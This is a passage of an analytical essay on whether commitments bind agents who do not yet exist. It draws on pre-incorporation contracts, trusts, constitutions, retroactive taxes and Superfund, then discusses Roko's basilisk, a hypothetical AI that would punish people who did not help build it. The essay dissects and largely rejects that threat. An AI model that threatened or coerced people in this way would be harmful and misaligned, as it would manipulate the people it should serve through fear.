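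Signatories may also gain rights. In *Braymist Ltd & Ors v Wise Finance Company Ltd* (2002), solicitors had signed a contract to sell land on behalf of a company that did not yet exist. When the buyer failed to complete the purchase, a judge let the solicitors keep the £5,000 deposit and awarded them more than £67,000 in damages and interest. The England and Wales Court of Appeal accepted that such signatories can sometimes enforce the contract themselves, but it allowed that a buyer might object that the other party's identity mattered.

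### Letting the company ratify

Other countries let the company ratify the contract. South Africa introduced this rule in 1926 and kept it in its Companies Act of 1973, which let a company ratify a written contract as if it had existed when the promoter signed. The company's founding document had to list ratifying the contract among its objects, and the promoters had to file copies of the contract. If the company declined, the contract lapsed and the promoter owed nothing. Cassim thought this unfair to the other party, because promoters know more about whether the company will ratify and often control the decision.

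South Africa's *Companies Act, 2008*, whose rules on forming companies took effect on 1 May 2011, moved the risk to the people who sign for a company that does not yet exist. Under section 21, they are jointly and severally liable if nobody forms the company or the company rejects the contract, so the other party can claim the full amount from any of them. Mondaq's *Pre Incorporation Contracts Explained* adds that the company has three months to decide, and that if it does nothing, it is treated as having ratified the contract from the date of signing.

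Malaysia's Companies Act of 1965 also allowed ratification, but Cassim lists Malaysia among the countries that held the signatory liable until the company ratified. Gross explains in *Liability on Pre-Incorporation Contracts* that most US states let a company adopt its promoters' contract without making a new one. The company's obligations then date from the adoption. Courts can infer adoption if the company knowingly accepts the contract's benefits, since otherwise it could keep them and escape the burdens.

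| Rule | What makes the contract bind the company | Starting date | Who bears the risk until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | a new contract, which the other party must accept | the new contract | the signatory, unless agreed otherwise |
| Most American states | adoption, including by conduct | adoption | usually the promoter |
| Malaysia, 1965 Act | ratification | the original contract | the signatory |
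| South Africa, 1973 Act | ratification, with formalities | the original contract | the other party |
| South Africa since 2011 | ratification, or three months' silence | the original contract | the signatories |

Under the British and American rules, a company can take on obligations only once it exists. The Malaysian and South African rules backdate its obligations, as if it had existed earlier. But backdating does not give the other party an earlier commitment from the company. If a promoter signs in January and the company ratifies in March, the law treats the company as a party since January, but in January nobody could be certain that it would ratify.

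The South Australian committee went further and proposed that the contract should bind the company automatically if the person who signed it had authority to make such contracts once the company existed. The company would then have the obligation from the start, with no chance to refuse it. The committee described the usual objection as "ontological prejudices". Nothing in logic seems to prevent such a rule, since legislators decide what every other company owes and courts can seize its assets if it doesn't pay. Bob could likewise owe Alice a debt from the moment he exists, but it would constrain him only if some court had power over him.

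### What Alice could rely on

Companies often have a reason to ratify because the other party has yet to perform. For example, a hotel that needs wine will ratify its promoters' contract so that the wine gets delivered. But Alice has already helped by the time Bob exists, so if he can choose whether to ratify, he will decline, because ratifying would leave him with 80 instead of 100.

The American rule about accepting benefits fits best when the company could have refused the goods or services. It may not help her, because Bob never had a chance to refuse help that was complete before he existed.

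Gross describes a case from Palestine in the 1940s that resembles the reward version of the game. A man lent money to promoters who promised him a job in their future company. The company ratified the agreement but soon refused to employ him. The court applied the English rule and held that the ratification had no effect, so the promoters were still liable but the company was not. In a similar case, an investor could recover nothing because the company was not a party to the contract and the promoter had left the country.

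Alice is therefore relying on the founder. If the founder is liable for the 20 and can pay it, Alice can help without knowing anything about Bob. Under the South African Act of 1973, she would not have had this protection and would have had to judge whether Bob would ratify.

None of this lets the founder commit Bob to the threat. A contract needs Alice's agreement, and she has no reason to agree that Bob may punish her for refusing a favour.

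### Money held in trust

A founder who cannot obligate Bob may still be able to constrain him. The simplest method is to leave the money with a trustee, as Bob could have done if he had existed in time. The trustee already exists and has a legal duty to pay Alice the 20 if she helps, and she can sue if the trustee doesn't pay. If the money is the founder's own, Bob ends with the full 100. If the founder wants Bob to bear the cost, she can leave him property on condition that the first 20 goes to Alice.

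A trust is less useful for punishment. Courts generally enforce private trusts for the people who benefit from them, and nobody benefits from a trust whose purpose is to make Alice suffer. Even if the punishment were lawful, the founder would need a trustee who would carry it out even though nobody could force him to.

### Constitutions and later generations

Founders of states try to constrain people who have not yet been born. Thomas Jefferson thought they had no right to do this. In a letter to James Madison on 6 September 1789, he argued that the earth belongs to the living, and that one generation has no more authority over the next than one independent nation has over another. He calculated from mortality tables that more than half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, and that no generation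 should leave debts that take longer than that to repay.

Jefferson argued that the power to repeal laws does not make later generations as free as they would be if the laws expired, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can all prevent repeal. The same worry applies to South Africa's three-month rule, under which a company that does nothing takes on its founders' contract. Whoever sets the default has some influence over the result, even if the later party is free to object.

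Madison replied in February 1790 that some debts, such as those from the American Revolution, are mainly for the benefit of posterity. He thought people who enjoy improvements made by the dead owe something in return. This is close to the argument that Bob should pay Alice out of gratitude. If Madison is right, later generations have an obligation, but they can still ignore it.

The United States Constitution had already made a commitment of this kind. Article VI made debts from before the Constitution's adoption as valid against the new government as they had been against the old one. Congress arranged in 1790 to pay those debts, although creditors who exchanged old certificates for new bonds generally accepted less interest. Alexander Hamilton, the Treasury Secretary, appealed to justice but also stressed that the country would need to borrow again. The government therefore had a forward-looking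 reason to pay, which Bob lacks if he will never need anyone else's help.

Jon Elster had compared constitutions to the ropes that held Odysseus, but he retracted much of this in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). Odysseus chose to bind himself, while people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, such as their political opponents or a future majority. Elster also doubted that constitutions always have the power to bind. Odysseus had a crew who could hear neither the Sirens nor his orders, but a society that wants to bind itself has nobody outside it to enforce the commitment.

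The American slave trade illustrates his point about binding others. The Constitution barred Congress from prohibiting the import of slaves before 1808 and protected that clause from amendment until then. The delegates who insisted on it were protecting their states' interests against a national majority that might have banned the trade sooner. The restriction held for twenty years because the states that wanted it were still there to defend it. Congress banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day it could.

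### Building in a disposition

A founder who designs Bob can also decide what he will want. If she makes him value paying his helpers at more than 20, he will pay Alice without any court or trustee. This desire may also last longer than a rule imposed from outside, because Bob has a reason to look for a way around a rule he dislikes but no obvious reason to get rid of his own wish to pay.

A founder who cares only about Bob would gain from building in either disposition, just as Bob would have gained by binding himself, as long as Alice knows about it before she decides. A threat would be worth building in even if its chance of working were only slightly above 1 in 21.

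A founder who cares about Alice as much as Bob will be more reluctant to use threats. If the threat works, Alice loses 10 and Bob gains 100, for a combined gain of 90. If it fails, they lose a combined 55. The founder should therefore build in the disposition to punish only if the threat has more than about a 38% chance of working. The promise doesn't have this drawback, because nobody loses anything if Alice turns it down.

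But the founder can also change her mind. Once Alice has decided, a founder who cares only about Bob's total is in the same position as a causal agent building a successor, and has no reason to build in either disposition. Showing Alice the plans beforehand does not help if the founder can alter them afterwards.

Alice therefore needs something that holds the founder to the plan, such as the rule in *Kelner v Baxter*. If the founder has to pay the 20 herself unless Bob does, and cares more about her own money than about his, she will prefer to build a Bob who pays. When the commitment is a threat, Alice has to ask whether the founder would still want her punished after Alice had refused, and would still control the project. If someone else takes over before Bob is finished, his disposition will depend on what that person wants.

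## Can rewards and punishments announced later change earlier decisions?

A founder who changes her plans for Bob after Alice has decided can't influence Alice's decision. Similarly, a government can't influence past conduct by passing a law about it. But people may have expected such a law, and that expectation may have affected what they did.

Suppose a factory owner can dispose of her waste safely for an extra 10, or legally dump it for nothing. A later government may decide that dumping was harmful and charge her 50 for having done it. If she cares only about money, she will pay for safe disposal when

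(probability of the penalty) × (size of the penalty) > (cost of avoiding it)

If she thinks the penalty has a probability of 0.1, she expects dumping to cost her 5 on average, so she dumps. If she thinks the probability is 0.3, she expects dumping to cost 15, so she pays the 10. She is indifferent at 0.2, which was also Alice's threshold when she was guessing whether Bob would punish her.

Only the owner's estimate of the probability affects her decision. If she puts it at 0.1 and is penalized anyway, she loses 50 and the penalty has prevented nothing. If she puts it at 0.3, she disposes of the waste safely even if no government ever passes the law.

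Her estimate combines several uncertain steps. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that a law against dumping will pass, a 50% chance that it will cover earlier dumping, and a 75% chance that officials will trace the waste to her. Multiplying these gives an estimate of 30%. If she thinks officials have only a 25% chance of tracing the waste, her estimate falls to 10%, and she dumps it.

The condition also assumes that safe disposal removes the risk completely. Suppose careful owners still have a 15% chance of paying the 50, because a court may make them share the cost of cleaning up a site that others contaminated. Spending 10 then lowers the chance of paying from 30% to 15% and saves only 7.5 on average, so the owner dumps. A future government can influence her only if it is likely to treat careful and careless owners differently.

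### Why relief can weaken good incentives

Economists and lawyers study this problem as "legal transitions". They ask what a government should do for people who made decisions under an old rule and lose money when it changes. These people may lose money even if the new rule applies only to the future. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, gives the example of an investment that pays off evenly over 30 years. If Congress raises the tax on it after one year, the investor pays the old rate for that year and the higher rate for the other 29.

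Governments often soften such losses by phasing a rule in, delaying it, paying compensation, or exempting investments made before the change (grandfathering). Most tax experts once favoured such protection because taxpayers had relied on the old law, according to *Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity, and the Benefits of Government Precommitment* (Logue, 1996). *Legal Transitions* (Graetz, 1977) challenged that view, arguing that people should take into account that policies may change when they invest, and that grandfathering gives them a windfall. Graetz still allowed for delays or phase-ins when a change would cause very large losses.

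*An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow, 1986) extends the argument from taxes to legal change in general. Kaplow compares the risk of a new law to the risks that businesses bear from markets and nature. If the state compensates people whose buildings flood, they will build too much on flood plains, because they keep the profits in dry years and pass some of the losses to taxpayers. A manufacturer who expects compensation if the government bans a dangerous product will likewise produce too much of it.

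Relief has the same effect on the factory owner. Suppose she still puts the probability of the penalty at 0.3 but expects the government to forgive 60% of it for anyone who dumped before the law passed, which leaves 20. She now expects to lose 0.3 × 20, or 6, so she dumps. Her expectation of relief caused the dumping, even though the government may think it is only being kind to people who can no longer change what they did.

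Kaplow thinks a government should sometimes make a new rule fully retroactive. If a product was harmful all along and officials have only just found out, a charge for past harm gives manufacturers the right incentive, provided they expect it. They will make less of a product they suspect is dangerous, and they will have a reason to investigate it before the government does. But if a product is harmless until someone invents a device that it interferes with, manufacturers who expect a charge for the years before the invention will cut production that does no harm.

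People who relied on the old law may feel that they had a right to it. Kaplow calls this reasoning circular, because people can reasonably expect relief only if governments usually give it. Their expectations therefore don't determine which practice a government should adopt.

Shavell (2008) gives a different reason for sparing some of them, which is that past compliance can reduce the benefit of a new rule. Suppose a factory causes 20 worth of harm, and an old law made its owner install a filter that prevents 16 of it. A better filter would prevent all 20 and costs 12. A new factory should install the better filter, since the harm prevented exceeds the cost. But in the old factory it would prevent only the remaining 4, which doesn't justify spending 12. Exempting the old factory is sensible even if it slightly weakens the incentive to anticipate new rules.

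### When people can predict the law, and when the law improves

Logue (2003) argues in *Legal Transitions, Rational Expectations, and Legal Progress* that the case for retroactivity needs two assumptions. The first is that people have rational expectations, meaning that they predict changes in the law about as well as the evidence allows. The second is that the law tends to change for the better.

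If the first assumption fails, penalties arrive without having deterred anyone. An owner who puts the probability at 0.1 when the evidence supports 0.3 will dump her waste and later pay 50. Kaplow accepts that people can misjudge such risks. There is evidence that they underestimate the risk of serious floods, for example, and so build too much in dangerous places and buy too little insurance.

The second assumption matters because people respond to the law they expect, whether or not it is a good one. If a manufacturer expects the government to ban a useful product by mistake, it will make less of that product, and the public will lose something valuable before the ban begins. Kaplow assumes that new policies are good, and he says that relief can be beneficial when they aren't, because it reduces their effect. Similarly, the prospect of being punished by Bob gives Alice a reason to do what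 he will want, which may not be right or useful.

Logue thinks both assumptions are likely to hold in only two fairly narrow areas. One is product safety and environmental law, when courts or regulators extend liability because of well-confirmed scientific discoveries. Manufacturers can follow the science and predict where it will lead. The other is the closing of abusive tax shelters, whose users tend to be sophisticated and to know that Congress would object.

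*United States v Carlton* (1994) is an example of the second kind. In 1986 Congress created a tax deduction to encourage sales of company shares to employee ownership plans. An executor bought shares for an estate, sold them to such a plan two days later at a loss of $631,000, and claimed a deduction that cut the estate's tax bill by about $2.5 million. The next year, Congress retroactively excluded shares that the dead person had not owned. The Supreme Court upheld the change. The executor had followed the law as written, but he might have guessed that Congress had not meant to give the deduction to people who bought shares and immediately sold them.

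In an opinion published by the O'Connor Institute, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor says that Congress can't impose a wholly new tax retroactively, even though it would raise money. She reasons that people consider taxes when they decide what to do with their capital, so it is arbitrary to tax a transaction that was untaxed when they entered into it. She accepts that Congress must be able to adjust tax rates and deductions retroactively to balance its budget.

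Kaplow's argument about which policy a government should follow also assumes that everybody knows the policy in advance and that the government applies it consistently. He warns that if a government keeps announcing that it will give no relief and then gives it, people will learn to ignore the announcements. Citizens can learn about a government from what it did after earlier changes in the law, but Alice can't learn about Bob this way.

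### A tax that nobody expected

A penalty that nobody expects can't deter anyone, which may be an advantage if the government only wants to raise money. An ordinary income tax discourages some people from working because they keep less of what they earn. Levmore (1993), in *The Case for Retroactive Taxation*, argues that a surprise tax on past income avoids this problem, since people have already done the work. The government can then set lower future tax rates than it would otherwise need.

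The expectation condition explains why the same surprise helps in one case and fails in the other. If taxpayers thought the probability of the tax was zero, no tax, however large, could have changed what they did. Likewise, the factory owner would dump her waste if she thought the probability of a penalty was zero, even if the penalty turned out to be 5,000.

But Logue points out that Congress would have to convince taxpayers that it would not surprise them with another retroactive tax, at least for a long time. Taxpayers would find this hard to believe just after the first one, and they might even overestimate the risk of another. If they then worked or saved less, the advantage of the first surprise would shrink or disappear.

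A small retroactive tax isn't worth the trouble because it pays for only a small cut in future rates, and a large one makes any promise not to repeat it less believable. In 1993 Congress raised income tax rates for people with high incomes and backdated the increase to the start of the year. After complaints, it let the affected taxpayers pay the extra in three yearly instalments. Logue thinks the anger and the time spent arguing probably outweighed the gains from backdating. The House of Representatives later adopted a rule against considering retroactive increases in income tax rates, which he suggests may have been a way to commit itself. The commitment is weak because the House can waive its own rules.

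Kaplow describes the extreme case, a one-off seizure of all capital with a promise never to do it again. If people believed the promise, the seizure would raise a great deal of money without discouraging any saving. Governments that do this lose investors' trust, and investors keep their money elsewhere, so successful governments look for ways to commit themselves not to do it. Kaplow distinguishes such seizures from ordinary reform by how people would respond if they expected them. People who expect the government to seize dangerous goods will buy fewer of them, while people who expect it to seize all wealth will produce less of everything.

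A government gains by collecting money for past conduct, whereas Bob does not gain by punishing, so people have good reason to expect the government to collect. The money also tempts it to penalise harmless conduct.

### Old waste and the Superfund law

The United States introduced retroactive liability on a large scale in December 1980 with the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, usually known as Superfund. The law can make companies pay to clean up waste they disposed of legally and without negligence, including waste from before 1980. If several companies used a site and nobody can separate their shares of the damage, the government can claim the full cost from any of them.

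The Olin Corporation agreed to pay all the costs of cleaning up part of its contaminated site in Alabama, in a settlement that covered disposal before and after the law took effect. The trial judge ruled, on a question neither side had raised, that the law did not apply to the earlier disposal. A federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, overturned his ruling in 1997. But courts sometimes reject retroactive liability. In 1998 the Supreme Court stopped the government from making Eastern Enterprises pay for retired miners' health care under a 1992 law, because the company had left the coal business in 1965. A company trying to predict its future liability would therefore have had to predict court rulings as well as legislation.

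Superfund could have deterred dumping before 1980 only if companies had expected something like it while they could still dispose of their waste differently. At Love Canal in New York State, the site that did most to bring about the law, the Hooker company buried chemicals from 1942 to 1953. It then sold the land to the local school board for $1, under a deed that mentioned the chemicals and excluded claims against the company. Hooker evidently thought somebody might one day make a claim, but it left the chemicals in the ground and tried to pass the risk to the buyer. In 1995, Hooker's parent company agreed to pay the federal government $129 million.

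The long wait would also have weakened the deterrent. At an interest rate of 5%, someone can cover a bill of 50 due in 27 years by setting aside about 13.4 today. A factory owner facing a penalty that far off would spend 10 to avoid it only if she thought it was at least 75% likely. Few companies in 1953 could have been that confident of being penalized under a law that Congress passed in 1980.

The Reason Foundation, an American free-market think tank, argues that punishing people for old contamination they could not have foreseen has no deterrent effect. The expectation condition supports this for companies that had no idea their waste was dangerous, but not for companies that knew, because they could have expected some kind of claim even if they could not have predicted the details of the law.

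Such a law can let the government recover money as well as deter pollution. According to the Eleventh Circuit, the government sued Olin partly to be reimbursed for what it had spent dealing with the contamination. It can therefore have a reason to pursue old polluters even if none of them expected to be pursued.

Boyd and Kunreuther (1997), in *Retroactive Liability or the Public Purse?*, show that retroactive liability can also make companies less careful afterwards, because a company with large debts for past pollution may not bear the full cost of future pollution. Suppose a company is worth 60, and an accident next year would do 50 worth of damage. If it has no old debts, it can pay the 50, so it has good reason to prevent the accident. If it first has to pay 40 for past pollution, it has only 20 left to lose. When the public pays for the old pollution instead, the company has more to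 lose and so more reason to be careful.

Deterrence also depends on who bears the penalty. *Environmental Costs Paid by the Polluter or the Beneficiary?* points out that Superfund's costs fall on a company's current shareholders, who did not profit from cheap waste disposal in the past. Those who did may have sold their shares long before. This need not weaken deterrence if buyers foresee the liability, because they will pay less for the shares and the earlier owners will bear some of the cost. But if nobody foresees it, the owners at the time of the dumping can sell at full price and keep their gains.

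When behaviour changes before a law takes effect, it is hard to tell whether people anticipated the law or legislators were responding to a change already under way. *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation* (Malani and Reif, 2015) examines this problem with American laws that limited damages in lawsuits, including those against doctors. The number of doctors in a state sometimes changed before such a law passed. Anticipation is a plausible explanation because newspapers and changing insurance premiums gave doctors years of warning. Doctors also had money at stake before the change, since the new limits could apply to errors they had already made.

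This kind of evidence suggests that professionals respond to laws they expect soon. It doesn't show that chemical companies in the 1940s and 1950s anticipated Superfund. Their position was closer to Alice's, since they would have had to predict what a Congress not yet elected would demand.

### Why many countries ban retroactive criminal punishment

Henry VII became king of England by defeating Richard III at Bosworth on 22 August 1485. He dated his reign from the previous day so that fighting for Richard counted as treason. Parliament then convicted Richard's leading supporters by statute. Obeying the law could hardly have protected them, since their duty at the time was to serve Richard, the crowned king.

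In 1495 Henry's Parliament passed an act protecting people who served the king of the day from later charges of treason. Henry now needed men to fight for him, and they might otherwise worry about what his successor would do. The protection did not bind every later government. Sir Henry Vane, who had served the English republic of the 1650s, tried to rely on the act after the monarchy returned. The court answered that Charles II had been king all along, even in exile, and Vane was beheaded in 1662.

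The United States Constitution bars Congress and the states from passing retroactive criminal laws (ex post facto laws) and from convicting people by statute without a trial. The courts have limited the ban on ex post facto laws to criminal punishment, so Superfund and retroactive taxes can be lawful. The European Convention on Human Rights has a similar ban, but it allows trials for acts that were already criminal under principles recognised by civilised nations.

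People need fair warning to obey the law. The tax scholar Richard Pomp, quoted by Tax Notes, compares retroactive law to changing the rules mid-game and says it destroys people's ability to plan. In Kaplow's terms, people could plan around the chance of a new law as they do around floods. But although they can insure a factory or own shares in many companies, they can't insure themselves against ten years in prison.

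Advance warning of penalties also protects harmless conduct. Suppose someone would gain 3 from joining a lawful political party but thinks there is a 10% chance that a future government will impose a penalty of 50 on everyone who joined. The expected penalty is 5, so she stays out of a party she had every right to join, by the same calculation that kept the factory owner from dumping waste.

Abuse of power makes such cases more likely. A government that can invent crimes after the event can look at what its enemies have done and outlaw exactly that. Kaplow suggests that fear of such abuse may best explain the American bans on ex post facto laws and convictions by statute. He generally favours letting people bear their losses from legal change, but he treats the government's own behaviour as a separate problem that can justify protecting them.

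Bans on retroactive punishment prevent a state from punishing someone who exploits a gap in the law before legislators close it. Courts can narrow such gaps by asking what the old law, properly understood, already prohibited. After German reunification, courts convicted former East German leaders for their part in killings at the border between the two German states. In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v Germany* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the convictions. It held that East Germany's own laws had protected the right to life, so the leaders could have foreseen that the killings were crimes. It also held that they could not use the practice of ignoring those laws as an excuse, because they had helped to create it.

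### Inaction gives less warning

It is harder to give people fair warning that they may be punished for inaction than for harmful acts. Someone who worries about future laws against harmful acts can avoid anything that looks doubtful. But everyone is failing to do countless things at any moment, and a person who doesn't know that something is expected of her has no reason to ask about it.

In *Lambert v California* (1957), the US Supreme Court considered whether someone could be punished for failing to do something she did not know was required. Los Angeles required anyone convicted of a serious crime to register with the police after more than five days in the city. Virginia Lambert had lived there for years without registering, and a jury convicted her, although she said she had not known about the duty. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction because her conduct was wholly passive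 and nothing about living in the city would have alerted her to the duty. Lambert could at least have looked up the published rule, but someone punished under a rule that a government made later could not have.

Alice would also have to spend far more than the factory owner to protect herself. The factory owner can avoid one foreseeable penalty by spending 10. Suppose Alice can think of 100 future agents who might each want her help, and helping each one would cost her 10, or 1,000 in total. She puts the chance that any one of them will exist and punish her at 1%. With a penalty of 50, her expected loss from refusing any one of them is only 0.5, so she helps nobody. The threat of a larger penalty could change her decision, but she would then be spending heavily on agents, nearly all of whom will never exist.

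Some failures to act come with a warning. If an engineer kept quiet about a failing dam but broke no law at the time, a later government that punished her would be acting retroactively, but she could not complain that she hadn't known her silence mattered.

### Paying for work that people have already done

Rewards can influence earlier decisions in the same way. A person who cares only about money will do useful work if the probability of a reward times its size exceeds the cost of the work. Kaplow thinks governments should treat gains from legal change much as they treat losses. He imagines a government that begins to subsidise a field of research because a terrorist threat has grown. If it pays only newcomers, the firms that saw the need early get nothing. Firms that expect this will be less willing to start early, when their research would have been most useful.

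A government has to promise a larger reward when people doubt that it will pay. Suppose a tax credit of 20 would persuade a company to invest if it were certain to receive the money. If the company thinks there is a 20% chance that the government will cancel the credit first, it needs a promise of 25, because 80% of 25 is 20. Logue calls the extra 5 a default premium. He therefore argues that governments should commit themselves to honouring such incentives for people who have already invested, and he compares these incentives to government contracts. A government can also avoid the problem by paying the full credit as soon as the company invests, just as a patent holder would worry less about a later government if the reward came in cash.

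The best-known attempt to pay for past work on a large scale is by Optimism, an organisation that runs a network for processing Ethereum blockchain transactions. In July 2021 it published a plan, developed with Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, for retroactive funding of public goods, such as free software and educational material that many people use without paying. The plan assumes that it is easier to agree on what was useful than to predict what will be. A group of voters would reward finished work that had proved valuable. Investors who expected this could fund promising projects early in return for a share of the later reward.

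In its first round, at the end of 2021, Optimism gave about $1 million to 58 projects. It then switched to paying in its own digital currency, OP, and gave 10 million OP to 195 projects in 2023 and 30 million OP, worth roughly $100 million at the time, to 501 projects in January 2024. It held three more rounds in 2024, each for a particular kind of work, and the largest paid out 10 million OP. In 2025 it began making regular payments based more on measured results, such as how much other developers used a piece of software.

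The people who received money in the first round had mostly done their work before they could have known about the scheme, so the payment can't explain why they did it. Later recipients had seen the earlier rounds and could expect more. That expectation may have helped raise the number of projects from 58 to 501, but a larger fund also attracts more applications from people who would have done the same work for nothing. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare how much work people did when they expected a reward with how much similar people did when they didn't.

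Optimism has made its promise more credible by reserving about a fifth of its original supply of OP for retroactive funding. It also has a continuing reason to pay, since it wants developers to keep building for its network. The reserve gives developers less certainty than a contract would, because voters decide who deserves the money and the value of OP can fall sharply between the work and the payment.

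Someone who does something useful can issue an impact certificate for it and sell the certificate to an investor, who gains the chance of a later reward. If a funder later wants to reward the work, it buys the certificate from whoever owns it then. The researcher Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2014, and in 2015 he and Katja Grace tried it on a small scale by buying certificates from people who had completed charitable projects.

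Suppose a project costs 10, and there is a 30% chance that a funder will pay 50 for the certificate, so the certificate is worth 15 on average. A person who can't afford to gamble might not do the work, but an investor with many certificates could pay her 12 in advance. She then gains 2 for certain, and the investor expects to gain 3.

Alice could sell such a certificate in the reward version of the game. Without it, she won't help if she thinks Bob is only 40% likely to pay her the 20, because helping costs her 10 and she would expect to get back only 8. An investor who thinks Bob is 70% likely to pay would value the certificate at 14 and could offer her 12 for it. Alice would then help without needing to trust Bob, and the investor would bear the risk that he doesn't pay.

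## Roko's basilisk: whether the threat works and whether it can be refused

In July 2010, Roko posted an argument on LessWrong about punishment by an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. The punishment would be aimed at people personally, so nobody could take it over for them, whereas an investor can take over the risk that Bob won't pay Alice.

### What Roko argued

Roko was responding to a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, that a powerful AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Yudkowsky called this goal coherent extrapolated volition. Roko asked how an AI with this goal would regard the years before it existed. It could do enormous good, so it would want people to have created it as early and as safely as possible.

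Roko suggested that the AI might therefore have precommitted to punish people who knew about the risk of human extinction but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing it. People who expected the punishment would give more, which would make a good outcome more likely. He thought the AI would particularly target people who had considered this possibility, because they were best placed to work out what it would do. He admitted that this would be unjust, but thought a utilitarian would accept this kind of injustice.

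A causal agent would not carry out such a threat, so Roko relied on timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky had also developed. If Alice knows Bob's program, her decision depends on what that program would do to her. Two agents who understand each other this well can cooperate across time. Roko argued that the later agent could apparently also blackmail the earlier one.

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI with the goal Yudkowsky had proposed, not that people should donate. Another user objected that threats of torture would make people storm the institute where Yudkowsky worked rather than send it money. Roko agreed and said he was on the side of the mob. He wanted an AI designed so that it could not threaten people trying to reduce the risk of extinction.

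### The ban and the story it produced

Yudkowsky replied angrily, called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its comments, and banned the subject from the forum for about five years. He told readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive to carry out their threats. He also wanted to spare people nightmares, because Roko had said that someone at the institute was already having them.

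Outsiders took the ban as evidence that the forum believed the argument. A few months later, an anonymous editor added this interpretation to RationalWiki, a website that criticises fringe beliefs, and for several years its coverage was the main source on the incident. Because of the ban, LessWrong's users could not explain their views on their own site. In 2014 the magazine Slate called the idea "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". By then it was known as "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument supposedly put people in danger.

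Users who commented on Roko's post generally rejected his argument. Many pointed out that once the AI existed, it would have no reason to carry out the threat. Gwern, a longstanding member, later reported that only a few users seemed to take the idea very seriously. Some retellings describe the argument as a way to frighten people into giving money, but they cite nobody who used it that way.

Yudkowsky later said that he had never thought Roko's version was right, and that yelling at Roko had been foolish. He had been shocked that Roko apparently believed the idea would get its readers tortured and published it anyway. He was also afraid that somebody might repair the argument, and he saw no benefit to anyone in spreading it. This explanation fits his original comment, in which he doubted that anyone, perhaps including himself, knew enough to become a target. He therefore rejected Roko's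 argument without ruling out every argument like it.

### Five premises

Roko's argument needs all of the following:

1. The agent may exist even if this person does not help.
2. It will follow through by punishing her.
3. Her choice depends on the agent's actual policy, and not only on what she imagines its policy to be.
4. No rival agent threatens to punish her for helping.
5. She does not refuse to give in to threats.

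If we leave aside rivals and refusal, she faces the factory owner's condition with the probability of the penalty split into two parts. She has reason to help when

*q* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Here *q* is the chance that the agent exists without her help, *r* is the chance that it then follows through, *L* is what she loses if it does, and *c* is what she gives up by helping. With Alice's payoffs, she should help only if *q* × *r* is greater than 0.2, as before. If she thinks Bob has a 50% chance of existing without her, she has to be more than 40% sure that he would then punish her. If she thinks his chance of existing without her is below 20%, she should not help even if he is certain to follow through.

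For the threat to work, helping must also protect her from punishment. Roko's AI demanded everything its donors could spare, so *c* was large, and someone who gave half her spare income would have given up a lot of money and might still have been punished.

The threat can work only if her help matters to Bob but isn't essential. If Bob can't exist without it, *q* is zero and she can safely refuse. If he will exist just as soon and just as securely without it, *q* is high, but he gains nothing by threatening her. Roko's scenario falls between these cases because the AI will probably exist anyway but wants to exist sooner.

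### When many people decide whether the agent exists

One person's choice rarely determines whether a powerful machine gets built. Suppose 100 people are in Alice's position, and for each of them *q* is the share of the other 99 who help. If Bob exists, he has a 50% chance of following through, so a person who refuses expects to lose 25 × *q*.

| Others who help | Chance that Bob exists without her | Expected loss from refusing | Cost of helping | Better choice |
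|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 10 | refuse |
| 20 | 20% | 5.1 | 10 | refuse |
| 39 | 39% | 9.8 | 10 | refuse |
| 40 | 40% | 10.1 | 10 | help |
| 99 | 100% | 25 | 10 | help |

If nobody helps, Bob never exists and nobody loses anything. If everybody helps, each person loses 10, but nobody wants to be the only one who stops. Both outcomes are stable, but all 100 people prefer the one without Bob.

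Refusing is each person's best choice as long as enough others refuse. It requires confidence that fewer than 40 of the others will panic, but no sacrifice on their behalf. Forum users sometimes call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, but in that game each suspect does better by confessing whatever the other does.

One user added that people would first have to agree to build a machine that punishes those who didn't help, when they could build another kind. It is hard to see why they would agree on that.

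This reasoning is weaker if people build powerful AI for other reasons, such as profit. Then *q* may be high even if nobody gives in to the threat, and refusing together won't lower it. But an AI built for profit need not have any interest in punishing those who stayed out of the project, so *r* is then in doubt rather than *q*.

### Yudkowsky's replies

In 2014 Yudkowsky explained on Reddit why he thought the threat would not work. His first objection was that the AI would gain nothing by following through.

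He then admitted that his own decision theory weakened this objection. If an agent can have a reason to cooperate because another agent predicted its cooperation, it may have a similar reason to carry out a threat. If someone thinks the rescued hitchhiker should pay because the driver's forecast depended on whether he would, they can't dismiss Bob's threat merely because Alice has already decided.

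Yudkowsky's next objection was that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough about a future AI to become a target for its blackmail, even on purpose. To cooperate in this way, agents have to know certain things about each other, which is difficult even when both are trying. In the forum's version of the story, Alice has Bob's source code, but a real person has only a vague idea of what some future machine might do.

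Finally, a blackmailer like Bob does best if people believe his threat and he never carries it out. Suppose an essay about him frightens 100 people, of whom 60 help and 40 refuse. The help is worth 6,000 to him, and punishing those who refused would use up 200. If the essay would have had the same effect whether or not he planned to punish anyone, he ends with 5,800 if he punishes and 6,000 if he was bluffing. He has a reason to follow through only if enough people can tell whether he is bluffing and would have ignored a bluff.

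Alice would need very detailed knowledge of how Bob reasons to be sure that he wasn't bluffing. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would work to acquire that knowledge, since the effort would only give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threats.

Roko thought that people who understood the idea were in the most danger. If Yudkowsky is right, they would be in danger only if they had learned what the AI would do, and they can't learn that by worrying. Someone who has spent months thinking about the basilisk may picture it much more vividly than other people do, but that isn't evidence about its policy.

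Yudkowsky said he knew of further obstacles, which he kept to himself in case somebody found a way around them. Since nobody else can check them, they should carry little weight.

### Whether the dismissals are too quick

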